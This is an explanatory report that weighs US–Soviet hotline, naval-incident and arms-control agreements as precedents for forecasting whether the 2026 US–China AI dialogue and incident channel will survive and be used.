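# Superpower agreements and multilateral treaties as precedents for US–China AI deals

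## What have the United States and China agreed on AI, and what is there to forecast?

In September 2026 the United States and China announced that they would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of artificial intelligence and set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. A forecaster estimating how long such an arrangement will last can start from how earlier agreements fared, but must first decide which ones to count. One group is the narrow Cold War arrangements between the United States and the Soviet Union, such as the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow and the 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement, which set rules for warships and aircraft operating close together. The other is the broad conventions open to all states, such as the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty on nuclear weapons and the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention.

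A reference class is the set of past cases a forecaster counts, and the base rate is how often the outcome occurred in that class. The forecaster starts with the base rate as a probability, then raises or lowers it for whatever is special about the new case. Suppose someone wants to know whether a new café will still be open in five years. Of twenty cafés that opened in the same town a decade ago, eight lasted five years, which gives a base rate of 40 percent. Of ten businesses of various sorts that have rented the same premises, only two lasted five years, which gives 20 percent. Both counts are correct, so the choice between them depends on which past cases the new café resembles more. To settle that, the forecaster would have to find out whether the earlier businesses closed because of their cooking or their location.

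### The record from Geneva to Shenzhen

In November 2023, the United States and China both recognised a need for official talks on AI, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). Delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) lists American delegates from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department, and Chinese delegates from five government bodies and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

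Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a "mismatch" because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* attributes the difference to the two governments' aims. Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk, while Beijing treated the talks largely as another way to steady the relationship, much as it had treated climate talks. Sandia National Laboratories judged the outcomes "modest". The governments held no second round, and the channel did not survive the change of administration in Washington, as Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* records.

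Although the channel failed, the talks may have led to one agreement. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In mid-2026, Asia Society described this as the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached. The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the Geneva meeting with producing it, but its only evidence is that the meeting came first.

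The two governments had held no official dialogue on AI for two years after Geneva when President Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced that the two leaders had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, but gave no details of its scope. According to the same newsletter, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors and could begin within four to eight weeks. They began after about eighteen weeks. As late as 3 September, Xiao (2026) wrote in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the last official dialogue was the one in 2024.

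Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng finally met on 20 September. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, reported that the talks produced a proposal for a notification system for AI incidents that threaten national security. ThePrint reported that Washington also wanted to raise Chinese developers' alleged copying of American models, and feared a future Chinese model with the hacking ability of Mythos, a system built by the American company Anthropic.

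China's commerce ministry described the session as the first AI dialogue held under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). In 2024, the White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the foreign ministry led the Chinese side. Holding the dialogue under the trade consultations may help, since trade officials meet often, but it may also make the dialogue vulnerable to tariff disputes. The trade truce itself depends on short extensions, and in September the leaders extended it by only two months, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported.

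The commitment came out of Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government published its own account. The White House released a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on the last evening of the visit. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) the next day. The American wording below is as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

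| | White House wording | Chinese wording |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogue | "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "agree on the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Its purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next meeting | "will occur by November 2026" | "will occur in November 2026" |
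| The channel | "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "agree to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The American and Chinese versions match in substance, with small but real differences. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that, according to the White House, the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. A meeting in October would have satisfied the American version but not the Chinese one. Both governments described the channel as something they still had to build, and neither defined an incident. Berkowitz noted that nobody had explained which events would be serious enough to report or what notice each side would give.

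The negotiators seem to have known this. A person involved on the Chinese side said that time had been very short and that the two countries planned to take up specifics in November, according to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the US and China discuss in November's AI dialogue?"), a commentary from Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster. The commentary lists what they had to settle: what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, which incidents a government must report, how quickly and with what information, and what happens if it doesn't. It adds that the mechanism must not remain a verbal promise.

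According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that the leaders' coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but the September texts had also promised a working session between delegations. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("The US–China AI dialogue: what to discuss next") still described that session as set for November, and whether it took place before the month ended is unconfirmed. For forecasting purposes, the dialogue has had one confirmed meeting, in September, and the channel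 has been agreed but not yet shown to work.

The one new claim from Shenzhen came from Bessent, who told the broadcaster CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved when armed forces use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the understanding in two ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". If an AI chose a target in a small skirmish with no human involved, it would breach the first version but not the second. The report rests on Bessent's remarks and cites no written text. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained by 28 November how the understanding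 would work.

The setting was friendly, but the underlying disputes had not changed. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, listed AI chips and export controls among the unresolved disputes, and the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips that same week. The two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

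### What kind of agreement this is

Governments can put a commitment into several forms. In the United States, a treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the senators voting. An executive agreement also binds the country under international law, but the president can conclude it without that vote. A memorandum of understanding is a text that both sides accept, usually without legal force. An announcement is weaker still. Each government publicly states its understanding of what the two agreed, and they don't need a shared text.

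Everything the United States and China have so far agreed on AI belongs in the last category. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, observed that the September summit had closed without a formal AI agreement. The White House fact sheet, published a few hours after they wrote, added content but no formal agreement. The Chinese ministry's list includes a planned memorandum between the two militaries on crisis communication, but no such document for AI. The Lima affirmation of 2024 was a statement by two presidents, and the Shenzhen understanding rests on one minister's account of a conversation.

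An announcement has no withdrawal clause or notice period, so a government that loses interest can simply stop sending people, as happened with the Geneva channel. There may then be no date on which an observer could say the arrangement had ended.

Who takes part in an agreement and what it requires also matter for choosing precedents. A bilateral agreement has two parties, and a multilateral one has three or more. A multilateral convention here means a treaty open to all or most states. A risk-reduction measure, such as a hotline, commits states to communicate, notify or behave safely, but limits no weapons. A limitation treaty caps, bans or removes weapons or tests.

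The number of parties to an agreement doesn't determine how much they give up. The United States and the Soviet Union signed treaties that limited missiles as well as setting up a hotline, and an agreement among many states can require nothing more than an exchange of notifications. The hotline and the Chemical Weapons Convention differ in both respects, so if the hotline lasted better, a forecaster couldn't tell from that comparison alone which difference was responsible.

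The September arrangement is a bilateral risk-reduction measure, so at first sight the Cold War precedents apply, but a later deal could take a different form. *China-US launch AI dialogue* collects Chinese scholars' views on this. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University would extend the Lima affirmation to the other nuclear powers and bring it into the United Nations. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University argues that AI governance cannot become a closed club of a few technological powers. Xiao, also at Tsinghua, thinks a sweeping framework between the two countries is unrealistic and prefers narrow work where their interests overlap. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global regulation of AI while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The American position leaves little room for the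 wider schemes, and while it lasts, a narrow bilateral deal is more likely.

### The event to be forecast

"Will it last?" is too vague to forecast, because an agreement can stay in force after officials stop using it. Formal survival means the agreement is legally in force, whether or not anyone uses or obeys it. For a commitment with no legal force, the nearest equivalent is that neither government has withdrawn it. Dormancy means the agreement still stands but its meetings, calls or notifications have stopped. Use means officials turn to it when something happens.

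The short record on AI already shows that one of these outcomes can occur without the others. The Geneva talks went dormant after a single meeting. The Lima affirmation required no meetings, and Sun still treated it as a shared position in May 2026, a year and a half later and under a different American president. Someone who counted only formal survival would score the affirmation as a success without knowing whether it had changed any officer's conduct.

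The event worth forecasting is that, five years after the arrangement begins to operate and again after ten, it still exists, both states still accept it, and they use it when they need it. For the dialogue, counting from the September announcement, the dates are September 2031 and September 2036. For the incident channel, the count starts when the channel opens.

Forecasters have to fix some rules in advance, or the answer will depend on who is judging. A new name should not count as an ending if the successor does the same job; the two governments already use different names for the same dialogue. Acceptance fails if either government announces it no longer considers itself committed, even if the telephone line still works. Use is the hardest to judge. If there is a serious incident of the kind the two sides have agreed to report, the test is whether the affected government sent a warning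 through the channel and the other replied. If there is no such incident, regular meetings and answered test messages are the best available substitute. Governments may keep their messages secret, so forecasters should also say beforehand what will count as evidence, such as confirmation by officials of both countries.

The probability of the whole event is a product:

P(lasts) = P(exists) × P(accepted, given that it exists) × P(used when needed, given both)

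With invented figures of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, the result is about 0.49. A forecaster who used only the 90 percent rate at which agreements stay formally in force would put the chance of a working arrangement at nearly twice that. Any rate based on formal survival alone is an upper limit on the chance that an agreement works.

All of this assumes that the two governments make a deal. Lists of past agreements cannot show how likely that is, because they leave out negotiations that collapsed. If a forecaster gives an agreement on AI incidents a 30 percent chance of being signed, and a 70 percent chance of lasting five years once signed, the chance of both is 21 percent. Only part of the September arrangement is in place, since the dialogue has met but the channel has not opened. If the channel never opens, that should count as a failure to make a deal, not as a deal that broke down.

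## How have the hotline, the Incidents at Sea agreement and similar US–Soviet measures lasted?

Between 1963 and 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union made eight main agreements to talk in a crisis, warn each other of dangerous events or keep their forces from colliding. Neither side appears to have withdrawn from any of them, although the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991 and Russia had to take over its obligations. Officials' use of the agreements has been much less steady. On 20 November 2024 the Kremlin's spokesman said that the hotline, the best known of them, was out of use. The next day Russia used a channel dating from 1987 to warn Washington of a missile launch.

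### The hotline

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two governments came close to war with no fast way to write to each other. Soviet diplomats in Washington gave their telegrams to a runner. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) quotes the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, who remembered praying that the runner would go straight to the Western Union office without stopping to chat with a girl.

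Both governments had proposed a direct link before the Cuban missile crisis. According to *Hot Line Agreements*, a history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, the United States suggested one in April 1962 and the Soviet Union followed in July. Both proposals were part of plans for general disarmament, and Moscow would not separate the link from the rest. On 12 December, about six weeks after the crisis ended, American negotiators offered a set of measures against accidental war that the two countries could adopt one at a time. The two governments signed the hotline memorandum in Geneva on 20 June 1963. President Kennedy (1963) called it a "limited but practical step" and hoped that wider agreements would follow.

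The memorandum requires little of either government. Under the text in FAS's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), each must look after the equipment on its own territory, keep the link working continuously and deliver any message promptly to its leader. No clause obliges a leader to send or answer a message. The Americans deliberately avoided listing the situations that would justify using the link, beyond a general preference for military crises that moved too fast for ordinary diplomacy. That vagueness did no harm, because a leader can judge case by case what deserves a message. It will be harder to leave the use of the September 2026 AI incident channel this vague if governments have to report certain incidents, as the Chinese commentary by Yuyuan Tantian expected.

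The hotline carried written text over a telegraph cable, with a radio circuit as backup, although it is popularly pictured as a telephone. Moscow wrote in Russian and Washington in English, so the two governments exchanged teleprinters, four sets each way. The United States sold the Soviet Union the encoding machines. Each government prepared the coding tapes for its own outgoing messages and handed copies to the other's embassy, so the two could share a private line without revealing the codes they used for anything else.

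The two sides have replaced the hotline's equipment several times. An agreement of 30 September 1971 provided for two satellite circuits, one through the Intelsat network and one through the Soviet Molniya satellites. The satellite circuits entered service in January 1978, and the old circuits stayed open until then. The two sides then closed the radio circuit and kept the cable in reserve.

The next renewal came in a much worse political climate. President Ronald Reagan proposed adding fax machines in May 1983, and talks opened in Moscow that August. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, KAL 007, but the negotiators met again in January, April and July 1984 and concluded the agreement on 17 July. The *Agreement … To Expand the U.S.-USSR Direct Communications Link* (U.S. Department of State) covers technical details. For example, it sets the transmission speed at 4,800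 bits per second and has the Soviet side choose the Cyrillic keyboard layout. The fax machines began working in 1986 and allowed leaders to send maps and charts. Another exchange of notes updated the arrangement in June 1988. Either government could have let the link decay at any of these points, but both chose to pay for better equipment.

Leaders used the hotline in several crises. During the 1967 Arab–Israeli war, the United States used it to explain the movements of its Mediterranean fleet, which Moscow might otherwise have misread. The two sides used it again during the 1973 Arab–Israeli war and, as Ruhl notes, over the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The history that FAS hosts concludes that the link "has proved its worth", but it shares several paragraphs with the State Department's own narrative, so this is close to the US government's assessment of its own project. Ruhl is more cautious,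 because most crisis messages are secret and nobody can rerun a crisis without the hotline. The Afghan case also shows the hotline's limits, since it could at most let each leader know where the other stood, and Soviet troops stayed until 1989.

The main evidence on the hotline since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 is a statement from Moscow. TASS's *Moscow-Washington hotline not in use now* (2024) reports that the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, answered "No" when the Russian news agency asked whether the old channel was still active. He said the two presidents now had a special protected channel instead, which could also carry video, but that there had been no recent contacts on it. According to the Kremlin's website, Vladimir Putin and an American president had last spoken by telephone on 12 February 2022, twelve days before the invasion.

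The US and Russian militaries opened a separate line at the start of the war in Ukraine to avoid clashing by accident. In Reuters' *U.S., Russia have used their military hotline once so far*, an American official said that by late November 2022 it had carried one call apart from regular tests. The Americans had called to raise concerns about Russian operations near critical infrastructure in Ukraine. One call in nine months could mean either that few dangerous incidents occurred or that officers were reluctant to use the line.

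### The Incidents at Sea agreement

In the mid-1960s the Soviet navy grew from a coastal force into one that sailed to the same trouble spots as the American fleet. The two navies shadowed each other closely. Ships bumped, aircraft flew low overhead, and crews made threatening moves. Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* highlights two serious collisions between Soviet warships and American destroyers, in April 1970 and October 1971.

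The United States proposed talks on incidents at sea in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. Naval staffs then settled the text in two nine-day sessions, in Moscow in October 1971 and in Washington in May 1972. US Navy Secretary John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the Incidents at Sea agreement on 25 May 1972, during President Richard Nixon's visit to Moscow.

The negotiators finished the agreement by putting off their main disagreement. The Soviet side wanted fixed minimum distances between ships and aircraft, while the US Navy wanted general rules of conduct. Moss, a historian at the US Naval War College, explains in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute that Moscow gave way on the promise that the two sides could return to the matter later. They never settled it. In 2016 the chairman of the Russian parliament's defence committee still complained that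 the agreement specified no distances. A fixed distance would make a breach easier to prove, though it might encourage pilots to fly up to the limit.

The rules, as FAS summarises them, cover the kinds of behaviour that had caused trouble in the 1960s:

- Ships must avoid collisions, stay out of the other side's formations and avoid manoeuvres in heavy traffic.
- Ships that are watching the other side must keep a safe distance.
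- Crews may not simulate attacks on the other side's ships, launch objects towards them or light up their bridges.
- Pilots must approach with the greatest caution, and may not perform aerobatics over ships or drop hazardous objects near them.
- Each side should give notice, normally three to five days ahead, of planned actions that could endanger ships or aircraft.

Ships manoeuvring near each other use international signals, and the two navies added codes of their own. The signal IR1, for instance, means that a ship is doing oceanographic work. Ships must also warn others nearby when submarines are exercising. But the United States insisted on leaving out rules for submarines operating against each other, so the agreement does not cover some of the most dangerous encounters between the two navies. Such rules would have been awkward because a submarine's value depends on staying hidden.

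Article VIII of the Incidents at Sea agreement sets a first term of three years, followed by automatic three-year renewals. Either side can leave on six months' written notice. Because officials don't have to argue for each renewal, the agreement is easier to keep in force, but its formal survival is weak evidence that anyone values it.

Each navy sends complaints through the naval attachés, the officers posted to each embassy, and delegations from both navies meet once a year to review the past year's incidents. The first review opened in Washington on 14 May 1973, after an airline had lost the Soviet delegation's luggage. Winkler (2016) recounts in *Trust Began with a Lie* that the head of the American delegation falsely told Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev that the Americans were still searching the luggage, and that Alekseyev praised his honesty for the rest of the visit. The meeting produced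 a protocol, signed on 22 May, in which each side promised not to make mock attacks on the other's non-military ships.

### Did incidents become rarer?

Published accounts agree that incidents between the US and Soviet navies became less common after the 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement. In 1985 the US Navy Secretary, John Lehman, judged them far less common than before the agreement, according to FAS. Winkler, the agreement's leading historian, writes that incidents "dropped off substantially" in the first decade. A review of Winkler's history on Khabarhub adds that they became less severe. None of these statements includes incident counts from before and after 1972, so they show that incidents declined but not by how much.

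According to Bogart's (2018) review, the updated edition of the same history lists more than 300 reportable incidents from 1972 to 2016, or about seven a year. The total includes encounters with the Chinese navy as well as the Soviet and Russian navies, and it can be compared with a count from the 1960s only if both use the same definition of a reportable incident. Incidents also came in bursts. In April 1980 the Americans complained of eight around a single ship in sixteen days, more than the yearly average.

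Even a reliable count of incidents would not show whether the agreement reduced them, because the number depends on how often the two navies meet as well as on how they behave. If they met 1,000 times in one year and had 100 incidents, then met 300 times in a later year and had 60, incidents would have fallen by 40 percent while the risk in each encounter doubled from 10 to 20 percent. The American war in Vietnam, which had brought many of the ships close together, ended soon after the agreement began, so incidents might have declined somewhat without it.

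The handling of specific complaints is stronger evidence that the agreement itself made a difference. Lehman told reporters in 1983 that when the Americans saw a pattern of Soviet harassment, they raised it at the next review "and those practices stopped". He said the Soviet navy in turn objected to the way American aircraft joined up with its bombers, and the Americans changed their procedures. Lehman was defending an agreement that the US Navy ran, but he described concessions by both sides.

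### How the agreement came through crises

The first serious test followed the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. In spring 1980 the American landing ship *Harlan County* was observing Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea, and the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of repeatedly breaking the rules near it. The yearly review was due in Moscow on 12 May. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, writes that the head of the US Navy, Admiral Thomas Hayward, considered postponing the review. Civilian officials at the Pentagon had already thought about delaying it or moving it to Vienna.

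A legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, persuaded the Americans not to skip the Incidents at Sea review in Moscow. If they stayed away, the Soviets could claim that the Americans had broken the agreement and that the two sides would have to negotiate a new one. The review was also where a navy could seek redress for violations, and the Americans had violations to discuss. The delegation went to Moscow on time but declined lavish entertainment outside the capital. The Soviet officers were annoyed and kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

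Entertainment at the meetings stayed modest for the next few years. The Soviet delegation had toured New York and Newport in 1979, but in 1981 its hosts took it to the Smithsonian museums and a home and garden store in Virginia. Cutting back on sightseeing let American politicians show their displeasure while the meetings continued, and the talks themselves remained cordial.

After the Soviet Union shot down KAL 007 in September 1983, Soviet ships interfered with American and Japanese vessels searching for the wreckage in the Sea of Japan. The Americans protested through the Incidents at Sea agreement's procedure, and according to Admiral Sylvester Foley, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, the harassment stopped. At the 1984 review, another American admiral found the Soviet delegation very conciliatory and anxious to save the agreement. Both accounts come from American officers, but they describe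 the agreement working when relations were close to their worst.

In February 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American warships, the *Yorktown* and the *Caron*, in the Black Sea. The Incidents at Sea agreement applies only outside territorial waters, and the collision took place inside waters the Soviet Union claimed, so it was not clearly a failure of the agreement. The Americans were asserting a right of innocent passage, which lets a ship cross another state's territorial waters if it does so peacefully. The two governments dealt with the gap by writing down a shared interpretation of that right. According to an opinion piece on Fox News, they signed it at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, on 23 September 1989 and promised to settle any disputes over it through diplomacy.

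Later breaks in the yearly reviews are harder to date. The U.S. Naval Institute article mentions "breaks of several years" up to 2017 but gives no dates. A caption in Winkler's 2016 piece calls the 2012 meeting in Washington the fortieth annual review. Counting from 1973, it was the fortieth only if the navies had not missed a year, unless they numbered the reviews by calendar year. The breaks therefore probably fell between 2012 and 2016. In 2014, Russia seized Crimea and a US defence law forbade cooperation between the two militaries.

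The navies were meeting again by June 2016, according to U.S. European Command's *US Navy Statement on INCSEA* (INCSEA is short for Incidents at Sea). They met in Newport in July 2017 and again in July 2018, and the U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2019 Statement* (2019) confirms another review in Washington on 18 July 2019. They skipped 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic and met in Moscow on 25 May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021).

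That appears to have been the last review. Just before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Washington halted contact between the two militaries, apart from lines such as the one for avoiding clashes and an occasional call between defence ministers. Reuters (2026) reported that the two countries agreed to restore high-level military dialogue on 5 February 2026, after talks in Abu Dhabi. It is unconfirmed whether the naval reviews have also resumed. The agreement remains in force, but its yearly meeting seems not to have been held for five years.

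Regular meetings did not prevent dangerous flying either. On 12 April 2016 two Russian attack aircraft made several low passes over the destroyer *Donald Cook* in the Baltic, eight weeks before the two navies met in Moscow. In February 2017 another Russian attack aircraft flew within 200 yards of the destroyer *Porter* at more than 500 knots, and that November a Russian fighter came within 50 feet of an American patrol plane. Winkler called the 2016 cases "rare hiccups" in a 44-year record. They may equally have been deliberate signals, in which case the pilots knew the rules and had permission to break them.

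### The six smaller agreements

The other measures drew less attention. Two gave the governments general duties to warn and consult, and the rest set up particular routines.

| Agreement | Main obligation | What is known of its use |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents agreement, September 1971 | Warn the other side of nuclear accidents and of some planned missile launches | The 1988 agreement now covers most launch warnings |
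| Prevention of nuclear war, June 1973 | Consult urgently if there is a risk of nuclear war | No regular meetings or messages by which to judge it |
| Nuclear risk reduction centres, September 1987 | Keep a centre in each capital to exchange notices | Carried a launch warning in November 2024 |
| Launch notification, May 1988 | Give at least 24 hours' notice of launches of long-range and submarine-launched ballistic missiles | Russia confirmed American notices in November 2025 and March 2026 |
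| Dangerous military activities, June 1989 | Avoid hazards such as straying across borders and the harmful use of lasers | Moss counts it a success; little public evidence from recent years |
| Notice of strategic exercises, September 1989 | Give 14 days' notice of at least one major bomber exercise a year | Little public evidence from recent years |

The risk reduction centres have the best record of use since 2022. On 21 November 2024, a day after Peskov described the presidential hotline as inactive, Russia fired a new missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Peskov said Moscow had sent Washington an "automatic notification" 30 minutes beforehand, according to Meduza's *Russia pre-notified Washington about missile strike on Dnipro* (2024). Pentagon deputy spokeswoman Sabrina Singh confirmed that a warning had come shortly before the launch "through nuclear risk reduction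 channels", according to Rev's transcript, *Pentagon Press Briefing for 11/21/24* (2024).

Half an hour's notice is far less than the 24 hours the 1988 agreement requires. But that agreement covers only intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles, and Singh described the Oreshnik as an intermediate-range weapon, so Russia may not have been required to give notice. Moscow still had an obvious interest in giving it, because American officers watching the launch might have mistaken it for the start of a nuclear attack. The warning reduced that danger but did not restrain the strike on Dnipro.

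Routine notices of missile tests have also continued. In 2025, Peskov confirmed that Washington had given advance notice of a test of its Minuteman III intercontinental missile (CGTN, 2025). New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026 (Liang, 2026). The United States tested another Minuteman III on 3 March, and Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, said that Washington had again given notice and that the channels were working (C4 Defence, 2026).

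The contrast with the presidential hotline probably arises because staff at a risk reduction centre send a notice whenever a launch is scheduled, while a president has to decide to speak to an adversary. After February 2022, the two presidents went for years without speaking. A channel for AI incidents could follow either model, but the experience since 2022 favours the routine one.

### Why they survived

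These agreements require little of the governments that stay in them. The hotline needs some equipment and people to run it, and the Incidents at Sea agreement does not limit the size or weapons of either navy. A government that wants more missiles has a reason to leave a treaty that limits them, but it would gain almost nothing by leaving an agreement to answer messages, and it would have to explain why it had left. According to the Nippon Foundation, several other countries signed naval agreements with Moscow modeled on the US one, including Britain in 1986 and Canada and West Germany in 1989. The light obligations are a good explanation for why the agreements have formally survived, but they explain much less about how governments have used them.

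The agreements also work without inspectors, so neither side has to open its bases to the other. If a fighter passes within 50 feet of a patrol plane, the plane's crew see it, and they probably now have video. This advantage is smaller when a government must report something the other side can't see. A government could hide a nuclear accident on its own territory, so the 1971 agreement depends on its willingness to admit one.

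Both sides had something to gain from the Incidents at Sea agreement, because by 1970 the Soviet fleet was operating around the world and had as much to lose from a collision as the American fleet. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, an article that opposes a similar deal with Beijing, emphasizes the Soviet navy's global reach. Each navy made changes after the other complained, which fits this explanation. The balance of interests may have shifted by 2016 and 2017, when American ships were sailing near Russia's coasts and Moscow may have preferred to make them uncomfortable.

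Smith says the negotiations went quickly partly because the navies kept them politically low-profile. At the Moscow summit, the new missile treaties drew most of the attention, so politicians had little to gain by attacking a set of rules for ships. The agreement itself was public, since it was signed at a summit and Lehman praised it at a news conference. But the details of the complaints stayed private, which allowed officers to admit faults without embarrassing their governments.

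Winkler, the agreement's historian, puts the most emphasis on the naval officers' own stake in it. According to the review on Khabarhub, he considers the attaché channel and the yearly meetings essential to its durability. Captain Edward Melanson, a veteran of the American delegation, thought that the Soviet navy also valued the prestige of dealing directly with the US Navy, which set it apart from the other Soviet services. Yet in 1980 the head of the US Navy considered postponing the review meeting, and a Pentagon lawyer argued for going. Professional ties helped once the delegations met, but civilian leaders decided whether they would meet. Since 2022, the officers' interest in the agreement has not been enough to bring the meetings back.

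## Did these measures last because they bound only two states, or because they asked little?

President Nixon's visit to Moscow in May 1972 produced agreements of both kinds. On 25 May the two countries signed the Incidents at Sea agreement, which set rules for their navies. The next day Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the SALT I Interim Agreement, which capped launchers for long-range nuclear missiles, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted defences against such missiles. The launcher caps expired in 1977 and the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, but the naval rules are still in force. All three agreements had the same two parties, so the number of parties cannot explain why only one survived.

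### How the limitation treaties ended

Between 1972 and 2010 Washington and Moscow signed ten main agreements that limited weapons or tests.

| Treaty | In force | What it limited | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement | October 1972 to October 1977 | Launchers for long-range missiles | Expired after its five-year term |
| ABM Treaty | October 1972 to June 2002 | Defences against long-range missiles | US withdrawal |
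| Threshold Test Ban Treaty (signed 1974) | Since December 1990 | Underground weapons tests above 150 kilotons | No known withdrawal |
| Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty (signed 1976) | Since December 1990 | Large nuclear explosions for civilian purposes | No known withdrawal |
| SALT II (signed 1979) | Never | Long-range missile launchers and bombers | Never entered into force |
| INF Treaty | June 1988 to August 2019 | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | US withdrawal |
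| START I | December 1994 to December 2009 | Long-range missiles, bombers and their warheads | Expired; New START followed 14 months later |
| START II (signed 1993) | Never | Warheads, including a ban on land-based long-range missiles with several each | Never entered into force |
| SORT | June 2003 to February 2011 | Deployed long-range warheads | Replaced by New START |
| New START | February 2011 to February 2026 | Long-range missiles, bombers and their warheads | Expired with no successor |

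Russia took the Soviet Union's place after 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also became parties to START I because Soviet weapons were on their territory, but by the end of 1996 they had sent the last warheads to Russia.

These endings are different events for a forecaster. Withdrawal is a decision to leave an agreement that would otherwise continue. Expiry comes on a date both sides chose at the start, although it also means they didn't agree on an extension. A replacement can set tighter limits, as New START did when it replaced SORT. SALT II and START II never took effect, so they are evidence about the chance of concluding a deal, not about how long one lasts.

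SALT II had some influence without legal force. President Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but both governments largely kept to the limits until President Reagan abandoned them in 1986. It is the closest of the ten in legal standing to what the United States and China now have on AI, and it lasted about seven years.

Only the two testing treaties survive of the eight limitation treaties that took effect, whereas all eight risk-reduction measures between the same two countries remain in force. The testing treaties renew automatically every five years, and a limit on the size of tests barely restricts governments that are not carrying out large ones. The last declared Soviet test was in 1990 and the last American one was in 1992.

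### What each side gained by leaving

The ABM Treaty rested on the idea that missile defences would speed up the arms race, because each side would build more missiles to get through the other's defences. It therefore banned nationwide defences but allowed each country two defended sites. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site, with at most 100 interceptors. The treaty had no end date, but either side could leave on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests.

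The United States at first gave up little by accepting the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, since the interceptors of the 1970s could not have protected a country from a large attack. The Americans shut their only site in 1976, soon after it opened. By the late 1990s they wanted a limited defence against a few missiles from a state such as North Korea, which had fired a rocket over Japan in August 1998. Congress voted in 1999 to deploy one as soon as the technology allowed, but Russia refused to amend the treaty to permit it. President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal on 13 December 2001, and it took effect on 13 June 2002.

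Two days later the United States broke ground on an interceptor site at Fort Greely in Alaska, and the first interceptor went into its silo in 2004. The Americans could now also test defences on ships and mobile launchers, which the treaty had forbidden. Russia gained too, because on 14 June 2002 it declared that START II no longer bound it. It thus kept the right to put several warheads on each land-based missile, which was a cheap way to maintain a large force and overwhelm any future American defence.

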